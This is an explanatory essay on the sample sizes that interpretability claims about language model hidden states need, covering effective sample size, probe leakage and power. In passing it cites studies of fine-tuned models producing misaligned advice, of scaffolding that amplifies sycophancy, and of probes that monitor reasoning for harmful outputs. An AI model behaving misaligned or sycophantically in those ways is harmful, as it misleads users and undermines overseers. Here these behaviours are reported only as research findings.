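# Sample size requirements for claims about internal structure in language model generations

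## What these studies claim and what they count

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Interpretability researchers record the numbers the model computes as it writes and use them to argue that it has some internal structure: that it moves through a few distinct states as it reasons, that it represents a concept such as refusal or fear, or that a small set of its parts does a particular job. Nobody can examine every model, every prompt, or every text a model might write, so researchers generalize from samples.

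The sample size a study needs depends on what the researcher wants to claim, and counting the sample is harder than it looks. One response of a few hundred words yields hundreds of recordings, each thousands of numbers long, so a very large file may hold only a handful of responses and show very little of what the model does.

### From a prompt to a trajectory

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Each run passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token position.

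As a model generates text, the hidden states of successive tokens at one layer form a path, which *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls a horizontal trajectory. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) describes a typical way to record one. The model writes up to 512 tokens. The researcher then runs the finished text through the model again and saves the final-layer vector for the last prompt token and every token after it, so a response of T tokens gives T + 1 vectors. Other researchers save only one vector per sentence. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, prefer this because most movement between tokens reflects syntax, while the jumps between sentences are far larger.

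The same prompt can lead to many different trajectories, because the software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens are picked. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one different word near the start can change the rest of the text. A prompt therefore has a distribution of generations, and a single generation is one draw from it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked a model 100 times per prompt whether to interview a job candidate, and kept eight prompts on which its answers varied. On those, it said yes 46% of the time on average. Someone who recorded only one response to such a prompt would have captured the internal trajectory of a yes or a no largely by chance.

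*The Geometry of Thought* avoids the randomness of sampling by always taking the most probable token. This makes a study easier to repeat, although *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) notes that outputs can vary even at temperature zero. But it yields only one path per prompt and no information about the others, which are mostly what users will see if the model samples.

### What a "cognitive state" is

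Several of these studies report that a model passes through "cognitive states" or "reasoning states". Each such state is a label that some procedure assigns to a hidden state or to the step between two hidden states.

The procedures differ. Carson and Reisizadeh fitted one linear rule to predict each sentence's hidden state from the one before, then sorted the rule's errors into groups. Statistical criteria favoured four groups, which they interpret as phases such as systematic decomposition and answer synthesis. In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose the categories first. They label each token Reflection, Exploration or Certainty, according to which of three word lists scores highest from its hidden state. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) sorts hidden states into seven clusters and interprets them as functional stages of reasoning.

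Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, require a state to persist over time, govern how later hidden states evolve, and be recoverable from the recordings. By their measure, the number of states in effective use ranged from 2.6 to 5.8 across models. The counts of three, four and seven do not directly contradict each other, since the models and methods differed, but they suggest that the number depends partly on the procedure.

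These findings do not imply that language models have experiences. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotions that influence the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they stress that these "do not imply that LLMs have any subjective experience". A cluster that a researcher has named "reflection" is weaker evidence of experience than those representations.

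### The ten-generation study

The ten-generation study is a hypothetical example to audit. Researchers write ten prompts for an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), sample one 500-token generation for each, and save the hidden state at every token from one layer. This gives 5,000 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, or about 20 million numbers in total. A clustering algorithm sorts the hidden states into four groups, and the researchers claim that the model reasons by moving through four "cognitive states".

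How big is this study? There are at least seven answers.

| Level | One unit | Count in the ten-generation study |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One position in the text, with its hidden state | 5,000 |
| Sentence | The text between two full stops | About 250, at 20 tokens each |
| Generation | One complete sampled text | 10 |
| Prompt | One input to the model | 10 |
| Task | A family of prompts that call for the same kind of work | At most 10 |
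| Training run | One training of a network from start to finish | 1 |
| Model | One design, size and set of training data | 1 |

The levels are nested, and units that share a parent tend to resemble each other. For instance, tokens from one generation share a topic and style. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the general rule of counting units at the level where the experiment makes a new random draw. If a researcher observes one unit a million times and counts it as a million units, statisticians call the error pseudoreplication.

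The choice of unit of analysis can change a result's precision severalfold. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a model on narrow bad advice and found that 27.7% of its 2,100 generations on other topics were misaligned. Nadaf treats the prompt as the unit and gives a margin of roughly 7 percentage points either way. Treating all 2,100 generations as independent would have given a margin of 2 points. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, moved interpretability tools between 11 models, which make 110 ordered pairs. Their uncertainty intervals were two to three times wider when computed from the 11 models than when computed from the pairs.

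The training run belongs on the list because networks start from random parameters, and a different seed gives a different start. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in the seed. In one run, a single attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) was enough to carry the answer to a task, while another run needed five. Their accuracy was 99% and 97%, so the models' performance did not reveal the difference.

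Some findings vary less. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, searched nine seeds at each of four Pythia model sizes for attention heads that attend to the preceding token. Such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every case, but their location in the network was much less consistent. The claim that models like these develop such a head therefore held up well across seeds, while a claim about its location, such as "the head is in layer 3", did not.

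### Five claims

"The model has four cognitive states" could mean several things. Five interpretations, ordered from least to most ambitious, cover most of the claims in the literature.

| Claim | The count that limits it | The ten-generation study has |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern appears in these generations | Tokens recorded | 5,000 |
| It recurs on new generations from the same prompts | Generations per prompt | 1 |
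| It recurs on new prompts and tasks | Prompts, and tasks | 10, and at most 10 |
| It affects what the model does | Prompts on which researchers altered the pattern, and rollouts for each | 0 |
| It holds for other models | Training runs, and models | 1, and 1 |

A claim about these generations alone is a description. If the clustering code works, the four groups are in the data, and 5,000 tokens are plenty to describe them. Every other claim in the table is an inference about something the researchers have not observed, and the 5,000 tokens add little support for it. With one generation per prompt, researchers cannot tell whether a difference between two trajectories comes from the prompts or from random sampling.

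Showing that the pattern affects behaviour requires a different experiment, however many recordings there are. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their example. Suppose a researcher can predict from a hidden state whether the model will refuse a request. That shows that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier computation could drive both the hidden state and the refusal. To test whether the hidden state affects refusal, the researcher has to change it and see what happens. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this gap between what a study measures and what it claims among four main ways in which interpretability results go wrong.

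Sofroniew and colleagues found that, over 64 activities, the strength of a "blissful" direction in the model's hidden states correlated with how much the model preferred the activity (r = 0.71). They then added that direction to the hidden states for half of the activities, and the preference scores for that half rose by an average of 212 points on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. The sample size for the causal claim depends on the number of activities in that half, and hardly at all on the number of tokens the team processed.

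A study does not have to work through the table in order. Nadaf has strong causal evidence, because removing a small set of directions from the hidden states during fine-tuning cut misaligned generations from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. All of this evidence comes from one model, as Nadaf acknowledges. Harrasse and colleagues drew on nearly 13,000 problems, but their main claim is about what reasoning fine-tuning does to models, and for that they have four pairs of models, before and after fine-tuning. The pattern of switching between states became more distinct in all four pairs. If the direction of change were random in each pair, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. The result is suggestive, and another 13,000 problems would do little to strengthen or weaken it.

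### Standard error, confidence interval and power

Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that six of the ten generations end in the same cognitive state. The best estimate of how often this happens is 60%, and the standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays from the truth through the luck of the draw. For a share *p* among *n* independent observations it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/10) ≈ 0.155,

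or 15.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (1.96, to be exact) on either side, here from 30% to 90%. If researchers repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The formula is rough for samples this small, but an exact method gives much the same answer, 26% to 88%.

With 100 generations the interval would shrink to 50–70%. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times the data. Entering 5,000 for *n* because there are 5,000 hidden states would give an interval of 58.6% to 61.4%, which is too narrow because only ten generations had an ending.

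Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect of a given size, and researchers use it to plan how many generations to collect. Suppose the true share is 60% and they want to show that it is more than half. With ten generations, a conventional test (one that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time) rejects an even split only if at least nine generations agree. The chance of that, and so the study's power, is about 5%. Reaching the customary 80% would take roughly 200 generations. The same calculation in reverse gives the minimum detectable effect, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as the smallest difference that an experiment can reliably distinguish from noise. For a study of ten generations to have 80% power, the true share would have to be about 92%.

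*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) reports a pilot study that tested the model GLM-5.3 on 100 instances and found a gap of 8.8 percentage points, with an interval from −1.5 to +19.1. The interval includes zero, but the researchers estimated the pilot's power at only 0.25, so it could easily have missed a real gap. They estimated that they needed about 400 instances, then ran 1,000 and found a gap of 7.4 points (p < 0.0001).

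Such projections are noisy because they rely on noisy pilot estimates. For another model, the pilot found a gap of 3.8 points, which implied that about 1,800 instances were needed. A later run of 300 instances found a gap of 6 points, which was just statistically significant.

Statistical power can also differ between claims tested on the same dataset. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two groups of 1,200 responses from six models. Power was above 0.99 for the overall difference between the groups. For a correlation across the six models, the sample size was only six, and the 95% interval ran from −0.85 to +0.70, which rules out only strong correlations.

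### Questions for the ten-generation study

The announcement that the model reasons through four cognitive states invites these questions, roughly in the order in which a planner or a reviewer would meet them:

1. How many independent observations do the 5,000 hidden states amount to, and could a simple classifier recognize the four states in a generation it had never seen?
2. Would a second generation from the same prompt visit the same states? Would a new prompt?
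3. Would the clustering algorithm also report four states in data that contain none?
4. If the researchers broke the hidden states down into simpler features, would another attempt produce the same features?
5. Which components of the model produce the states, and on how many inputs must the researchers intervene to find out?
6. How many other models would they have to examine before they could drop the words "in this model"?
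7. If another group repeated the study, how likely is it that they would get the same result?
8. Which rival descriptions of the model would fit just as well, however many generations anyone collected?

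## Counting independent observations and fitting a probe

The 5,000 hidden states in the ten-generation study come from ten texts, and hidden states from the same text resemble each other. A formula from survey statistics converts the strength of that resemblance into a number of independent observations. The resemblance can also make a probe's score misleading. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as "the answer will be correct", from hidden states, and it can score well just by matching hidden states to a text in its training data.

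### What 5,000 correlated tokens are worth

Suppose researchers measure something at every token, such as how far the hidden state points in a "reflection" direction, and average the *n* = 5,000 values, each with variance σ². If the values were independent, the average would have variance σ²/*n*.

Now let any two tokens from the same generation have correlation ρ, and let tokens from different generations have none. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. A generation of *m* tokens has *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the sum of its values has variance

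*m*σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Adding this up over the *n*/*m* generations and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/*n*)(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

The statistician Leslie Kish named the second factor the design effect in 1965. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give an average with the same variance:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With *m* = 500 and ρ = 0.3 the design effect is 150.7, and the 5,000 tokens are worth about 33 observations.

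Longer generations barely increase the effective sample size. With the first 20 tokens of each generation it is already 30, and as *m* grows it approaches the number of generations divided by ρ, which is 10/0.3 = 33.3. The table compares two ways of doubling the data.

| ρ | 10 generations of 500 tokens | 10 generations of 1,000 tokens | 20 generations of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
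| 0.01 | 835 | 910 | 1,669 |
| 0.05 | 193 | 196 | 385 |
| 0.3 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 11 | 22 |

Medical researchers face the same problem when they sample patients from a few practices. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, where all the patients in a practice are identical and measuring more than one of them has no advantage.

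The value 0.3 is an assumption, and ρ depends on what the researchers measure. Whether a token is a comma probably has a ρ near zero, while a direction that tracks the topic of the text could have one near 1. Published values for model outputs vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, which made 2,400 observations equivalent to 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is a benchmark of maintenance questions, with about 45 generated from each rule. Answers to questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error on a model's score from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to separate three leading models that scored within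 a point of each other. Both studies measured correlations between answers, not hidden states, so they show only that 0.3 is a moderate guess.

The ceiling also appears when a model rates the same item repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

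The formula treats every pair of tokens in a generation as equally correlated. Neighbours are usually more alike than distant tokens, so ρ has to stand for the average over all pairs. Topic, style and the problem at hand last for the whole text, which keeps that average up. If the resemblance faded to nothing within a few dozen tokens, the average would fall as generations grew, and longer generations would increase *n*_eff. Generations also differ in length. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends using the mean cluster size for *m* if sizes vary little, and the largest size to be cautious. Finally, *n*_eff describes the variance of an average. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls it "a first-order heuristic" to put *n*_eff into a formula for proportions, as if the study had made 33 observations.

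Researchers who already have their data do not need to guess ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which start from the ordinary squared standard error and add a term for how much observations in the same cluster deviate from the mean together. The effective sample size then ranges from the number of clusters, if the observations within each are identical, to the total number of observations, if clustering has no effect. With ten clusters, the estimated standard error is rough. A simpler method is to average the observations within each generation and analyse the ten averages.

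Clustering can improve precision when the comparison is made within clusters. Suppose we want to know whether the "reflection" direction is stronger in the second half of a generation than in the first. Subtracting the first half's average from the second's within each generation cancels whatever the two halves share, including the topic. *Who Gets Named* put the same prompts to every model, which made its comparisons between models more precise, so a design effect "would correct in the wrong direction". The ten-generation study would still have only ten differences to analyse, but they would vary less than ten raw averages.

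### A probe that recognizes the response

One interpretability researcher showed that one can usually identify which response a token came from by its hidden state. The researcher recorded over 10,000 hidden states, one for each token, at layer 10 of a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, as it answered 50 multiple-choice questions. The researcher then trained a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to predict which response each hidden state came from, using five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, against 2% by chance. The accuracy was so high that the researcher suspected an error, but a random forest, a quite different kind of classifier, still reached 65%.

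For a probe that predicts whether a response's final answer is right or wrong, every token in the response has the same label. A random split of the tokens puts about four fifths of each response into the training data and the rest into the test data. The probe can learn to associate a signature shared by the vectors from response 17 with the label "wrong", and it will then label that response's test tokens correctly. It could do this even if someone had assigned the labels of the 50 responses by coin flip, but it would do no better than chance on a 51st response.

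The remedy is grouped cross-validation, which keeps all the tokens of a response on the same side of every split. If the model answered each prompt several times, all the answers to a prompt must also stay together, because they share a question and often a solution. The same applies to anything else the examples share. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses a dataset with several questions about each scientist. It found that splitting by question leaves the same people on both sides, which lets a probe exploit "person-specific regularities", so it groups the questions by person.

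Leakage of this kind has produced published results that did not hold up. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects such a result from an earlier version of the paper. Its data were pairs of replies to the same request, labeled with the reply a person had preferred, and one probe predicted that preference from the difference between the two replies' hidden states. The earlier version included each difference twice, the second time with its sign reversed. A random split by row then put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe's accuracy was 84.5% with that split and 61.5% on a larger sample split by pair.

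Leakage can also lower a probe's score. A second probe in Kirin's earlier version classified each reply on its own. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply to the same request was in the training data with the opposite label, and the probe tended to copy that label. It scored 21.75%, far below chance, and the earlier version interpreted this as a finding about how the model stores preferences. The corrected figure is 54.9%. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) had the same problem with paired examples. At one layer, the probe's accuracy was 24.4% with a split by row and 56% with a split by example.

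Exact duplicates are easier to miss. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) included a control in which a probe should have found nothing but scored almost perfectly, because some of the vectors were identical and copies were on both sides of the split. Keeping all copies of a vector on the same side removed the leak.

The effect can be small. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), where probes detected errors in reasoning traces, grouped and ordinary cross-validation agreed to within 0.003 AUROC for all five models. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But the researchers knew this only because they ran the grouped version, which takes almost no extra effort.

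Even with a grouped split, a probe can score well on unseen questions by detecting which ones are hard, without detecting anything about how the reasoning is going. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758 when splitting by question. On a second set of questions, the model's token confidence plus simple facts about the question did about as well as the hidden states. Kirin then held difficulty fixed by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it was detecting something besides difficulty. This comparison is impossible in the ten-generation study, which has only one answer per prompt.

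Another problem is that the labels for its four "cognitive states" come from clustering the same hidden states that the probe would read. If the researchers used k-means, the most common clustering algorithm, flat boundaries separate the clusters, so a linear probe can reproduce the labels almost perfectly. It would do so on new generations too, because k-means assigns any vector to its nearest cluster. High accuracy would therefore be weak evidence that the states are real. A better test would use labels from another source, such as people who read the text and mark where the model checks its work, and then check whether the probe finds those passages in generations left out of training.

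### One vote per response

Correlations need the same care. The researcher who ran the 50-response demonstration had worked with colleagues on 20 chains of thought, the texts in which a model reasons before answering. For each one, they used two measures of how sentences influence later sentences, one based on changes in the model's token probabilities and the other on the text, and tested whether the two agreed. Each measure gave a table of 1,000 to 40,000 entries per response. Pooling the entries would have given more than 100,000 data points and a tiny p-value. The team instead computed one correlation per response and reported the average and the number of positive correlations, which was 18 of 20.

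A sign test shows how strong that is. If the two measures were unrelated, each response would be about equally likely to give a positive or a negative correlation, like a coin flip. The chance of 18 or more heads in 20 flips is

(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 211 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0002,

where 190, 20 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get 18, 19 and 20 heads. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives *p* ≈ 0.0004.

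If only 11 of the 20 correlations had been positive, the two-sided p-value would be 0.82, and there would be no evidence of a relationship. Pooling entries across responses could hide this. With 10,000 entries per response, 110,000 entries would come from responses with positive correlations and 90,000 from responses with negative ones. A test that treated these entries as 200,000 independent coin flips would put the result 45 standard errors from an even split, even though changing the sign of two positive correlations would put the majority on the negative side.

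The sign test ignores the size of each correlation, so it loses some information. A multilevel regression that models responses and entries together would use more of that information, but it is harder to interpret. With 18 of 20 correlations sharing the same sign, the conclusion would hardly change.

### Why 4,096 dimensions make a perfect fit meaningless

Fitting a linear probe means looking for a flat boundary with one label on each side. In two dimensions the boundary is a line, and a line can separate any three points that are not in a row, however they are labelled. With four points, a line cannot separate some labellings, such as a square with one label on one pair of opposite corners and the other label on the other pair. In more dimensions, a flat boundary can separate more points under any labelling, and a hidden state here has 4,096 dimensions.

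Thomas Cover worked out the exact count in 1965. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling that some boundary through the origin separates. If a separating boundary can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. If none can, it yields one. Counting both cases gives the number of separable labellings of *p* points in *N* dimensions:

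*C*(*p*, *N*) = 2 × [C(*p* − 1, 0) + C(*p* − 1, 1) + … + C(*p* − 1, *N* − 1)],

where each C(*a*, *b*) inside the brackets is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. There are 2^*p* labellings in all. Dividing by that number gives a fraction that equals the probability of at most *N* − 1 heads in *p* − 1 coin flips.

A probe usually has an intercept, which lets the boundary lie away from the origin and acts as one more dimension, so *N* = *d* + 1 for hidden states of *d* numbers. Up to *d* + 1 points, every labelling is separable because there are too few flips to exceed the limit. At 2(*d* + 1) points, the probability that a random labelling is separable is exactly one half. For *d* = 4,096, those thresholds are 4,097 and 8,194 points. Around the second threshold, the share of random labellings that are separable falls sharply, from about 98% at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400.

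The ten-generation study has 5,000 hidden states, well below 8,194. The chance that no probe fits a random labelling of them is the chance of getting more than 4,096 heads in 4,999 coin flips. The expected number of heads is about 2,500, with a standard deviation of 35, so in practice this never happens. The researchers could label every token at random and still find a probe that fits all the labels.

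Cover's theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which roughly means that they do not line up in some smaller space. Random points satisfy this, but real hidden states concentrate in far fewer directions than 4,096, so the true threshold may be lower. Perfect training accuracy still does not show that a probe has found a real pattern, because the probe may have memorized noise. A probe that perfectly fits coin-flip labels in training would be right only half the time on new tokens labeled the same way. Only accuracy on held-out data from other generations can distinguish a real pattern from memorized noise.

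Regularization makes memorizing harder. It usually adds a penalty for large weights, so the probe doesn't fit patterns that need them. Another approach compresses the hidden states first, keeping only the directions in which they vary most. With 50 such directions, the half-separable threshold drops from 8,194 points to 102. This is why probes can work with far fewer examples than dimensions. Kirin's study of correctness used features with 24,576 numbers per answer and only a few hundred questions, but it compressed the features and penalized large weights.

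However, regularization probably does little to prevent leakage. A probe needs a complicated boundary to memorize labels assigned by coin flip, but each response has a strong, regular signature that even a heavily penalized probe can use.

Researchers also have to choose the penalty strength and the layer, and if they choose by test accuracy, that accuracy is no longer a fair estimate of how the probe performs on new data. Suppose they try 30 layers and test each probe on ten held-out generations. If every probe is guessing between two equally common labels, each has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. If the layers were independent, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one probe did so. Real layers resemble each other, which lowers that figure, but the best layer will still look better than it is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before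 Generation* (2026) avoids this by nesting one cross-validation inside another. It chooses the layer and penalty using only the training data, then scores that combination once on the untouched part, and still reports an AUROC of 0.881.

Held-out scores can also mislead when the test examples are few and differ in some obvious way. Yen tested whether a probe could distinguish cases where a model had silently corrected a wrong year in a biography (108 cases) from those where it had copied the year (62 cases). At the last layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.98. Yen then scored the same cases with 1,000 random directions, and the middle 95% of their AUROCs at that layer ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. Compared with a chance level of 0.5, the probe would have seemed to succeed at many layers, but after correction for having tried 21 layers, it beat the random directions only at the last one. Even that advantage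 disappeared when Yen drew the random directions to match the spread of the hidden states under test.

Researchers can also compare against shuffled labels, as long as they shuffle them between generations and not between tokens. If six of the ten generations ended in a correct answer, there are only 210 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.005.

### How many generations to train on

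*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to calculate in advance how large a probing dataset should be. The method compares two probes, for instance one that reads the tense of a sentence from BERT, an early language model, and one that reads it from GloVe, an older set of word vectors. The researcher measures the difference in their accuracy in a small pilot, then uses a bound from learning theory to find how many training examples would bring each probe within half that difference of its best possible accuracy. With both probes that close to their best, their order will not change. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a difference of 10 points, the method gives about 40,000 training examples.

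The recommended sample sizes were unstable and far too high. For BERT against GloVe, pilots of different sizes gave figures from 158,000 to 4.6 million, because the requirement grows with the inverse square of a gap that the pilot measures poorly. Yet 16,384 training sentences and 4,096 test sentences were enough to detect the difference reliably. The theoretical bound behind the recommendations also contains an error. It depends on the number of possible probes, which Zhu and colleagues calculate by multiplying the number of values each weight can take by the number of weights. They should have raised the first number to the power of the second, which increases the 40,000 figure to more than 70 million. The support for the method therefore comes from the simulations, not the bound. The method also assumes independent examples, so 40,000 tokens from 80 generations would not meet the requirement.

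The paper is now mostly of historical interest, but its simulations still illustrate that smaller differences take more test examples to detect. With random noise added to the GloVe vectors, 1,024 test examples were enough to tell the noisy version from the original. With noise of about a third of that variance, it took up to 16,384.

A more direct method is to draw a learning curve by training on a quarter of the generations, then half, then all of them, and checking whether held-out performance is still rising. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports such a curve for a system that predicts whether a model's response will be harmful. A probe estimates the probability of harm at each token from the model's hidden states as it reasons, and a second classifier uses the shape of that series, including its trend and where it settles. Performance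 on a separate dataset rose steeply up to a few thousand training trajectories and was nearly flat after that.

That curve is for the second classifier, which uses summary features of a probability. The underlying probe has between 46 and 86 million parameters, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues say that training it needs more data. A few thousand generations is therefore a reasonable first guess for a small classifier on a similar task, but the curve doesn't show how many a larger probe needs. The ten-generation study would fall at the very start of any such curve.

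Adding more tokens from the same responses is no substitute for adding more responses. Grouped cross-validation makes the test fair, but the probe can still fit peculiarities of the responses it was trained on, and extra tokens from those responses may make this worse. The researcher who ran the 50-response demonstration once solved this by keeping only one token from each response. Pooling, which combines all the tokens of a response into one vector, often keeps more of the information. Across the models and training sets that Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried, probes that used only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.91 for probes that averaged over the tokens.

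### How many generations to test on

The size of the test set determines how precisely we can estimate the probe's accuracy. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for two probes, one with 80% accuracy on the test generations and one with 60%.

| Independent test generations | Interval at 80% accuracy | Interval at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44–97% | 26–88% |
| 100 | 71–87% | 50–70% |
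| 1,000 | 77–82% | 57–63% |

With ten generations, even a probe that scores 80% might be no better than chance. A perfect ten out of ten would only put the true accuracy above 69%. A hundred generations are enough to show that an 80% probe beats chance, but for a 60% probe the confidence interval still just includes 50%.

Large studies also have to count the right unit. *ChainSearch* (2026) labelled 6.9 million token positions but split its data by reasoning trace, with 83,354 traces for training, 15,899 for choosing settings and 16,114 for the final test. For a claim about new traces, the sample size is therefore 16,114, which is still ample.

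These intervals assume that both outcomes are common. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a probe that always predicts "correct" will be 95% accurate. AUROC does not reward such a probe, but its precision depends heavily on the number of examples of the rarer outcome. Kirin first used 170 logic questions to test whether hidden states improve on simple features such as answer length. The held-out part contained only about 19 incorrect answers, and the estimated gain in AUROC was 0.141, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.290. With 510 new questions, the estimate fell to 0.095 and the interval narrowed to between 0.038 and 0.157. Testing a probe on 100 wrong answers from a model that errs 5% of the time requires about 2,000 independent generations.

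## How many generations per prompt, and how many prompts

Researchers collecting 1,000 generations could sample ten prompts 100 times each or 1,000 prompts once each. The first design shows in detail how the model's answers to the same request vary, while the second gives a much better estimate of what the model does in general.

### The rate of a behaviour on one prompt

Suppose researchers sample ten generations from one prompt, and five enter a state the researchers have named "checking". The best estimate of the rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 76%. If 50 of 100 generations entered that state, the interval would run from 40% to 60%.

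These are Wilson intervals, which contain every true rate that would put the observed share within 1.96 standard errors of it. The simpler interval calculates its standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), from the observed share *p*. If a behaviour never appears in ten generations, that standard error is zero and the interval has no width. The simpler interval also relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 observations, the simpler 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative.

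When a behaviour never appears in a sample, the useful number is an upper limit on its true rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of no occurrences in *n* generations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds 26% for ten generations, or 3% for 100. Dividing 3 by the number of generations approximates this limit. A model that never "checks" in ten generations could still do so a quarter of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of generations, researchers need 299 generations.

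### Detecting a difference between two conditions

Most studies compare rates, for instance with and without some change to the hidden states. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to clear that bar, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting the true difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for the number of generations per condition gives

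*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Distinguishing a rate of 50% from 70% takes about 90 generations per condition, 50% from 60% takes about 390, and 50% from 55% takes nearly 1,600.

The formula assumes that generations are independent. This holds if they all come from one prompt and the claim is about that prompt, or if each comes from a different, randomly chosen prompt. With several generations from each of several prompts, researchers have to account for chance variation both in which prompts were chosen and in what the model generated from each one.

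### Dividing a fixed budget

Each prompt has its own rate. A study's average can be off because the researchers happened to choose prompts with high rates, or because the generations they sampled from those prompts happened to lean one way. With *P* prompts and *R* generations from each, the variance of the average is

σ_b²/*P* + σ_w²/(*P* × *R*),

where σ_b² is the variance of the rates between prompts and σ_w² is the average variance within a prompt. More prompts shrink both terms, but more generations per prompt shrink only the second.

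For example, suppose the overall rate is 50% and the rates of individual prompts have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Then σ_b² = 0.09. The two variances must add up to 0.25, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 50% rate, so σ_w² = 0.16.

| Prompts | Generations per prompt | Total generations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.8 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10.3 points |
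| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

If the variance between prompts is 0.09, the standard error with ten prompts can't fall below √(0.09/10), or 9.5 percentage points, no matter how many times each prompt is sampled. Sampling 100 prompts once each gives about half the standard error of sampling ten prompts 100 times each, with a tenth as many generations.

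With *P* prompts and *R* generations per prompt, if the total *N* = *P* × *R* is fixed, the variance of the estimated mean is (*R*σ_b² + σ_w²)/*N*, where σ_b² is the variance between prompts and σ_w² is the variance within them. This is smallest when *R* = 1, whatever the values of the two variances. If prompts differ at all and new ones take no extra effort to obtain, a new prompt adds more precision than another generation from an old one.

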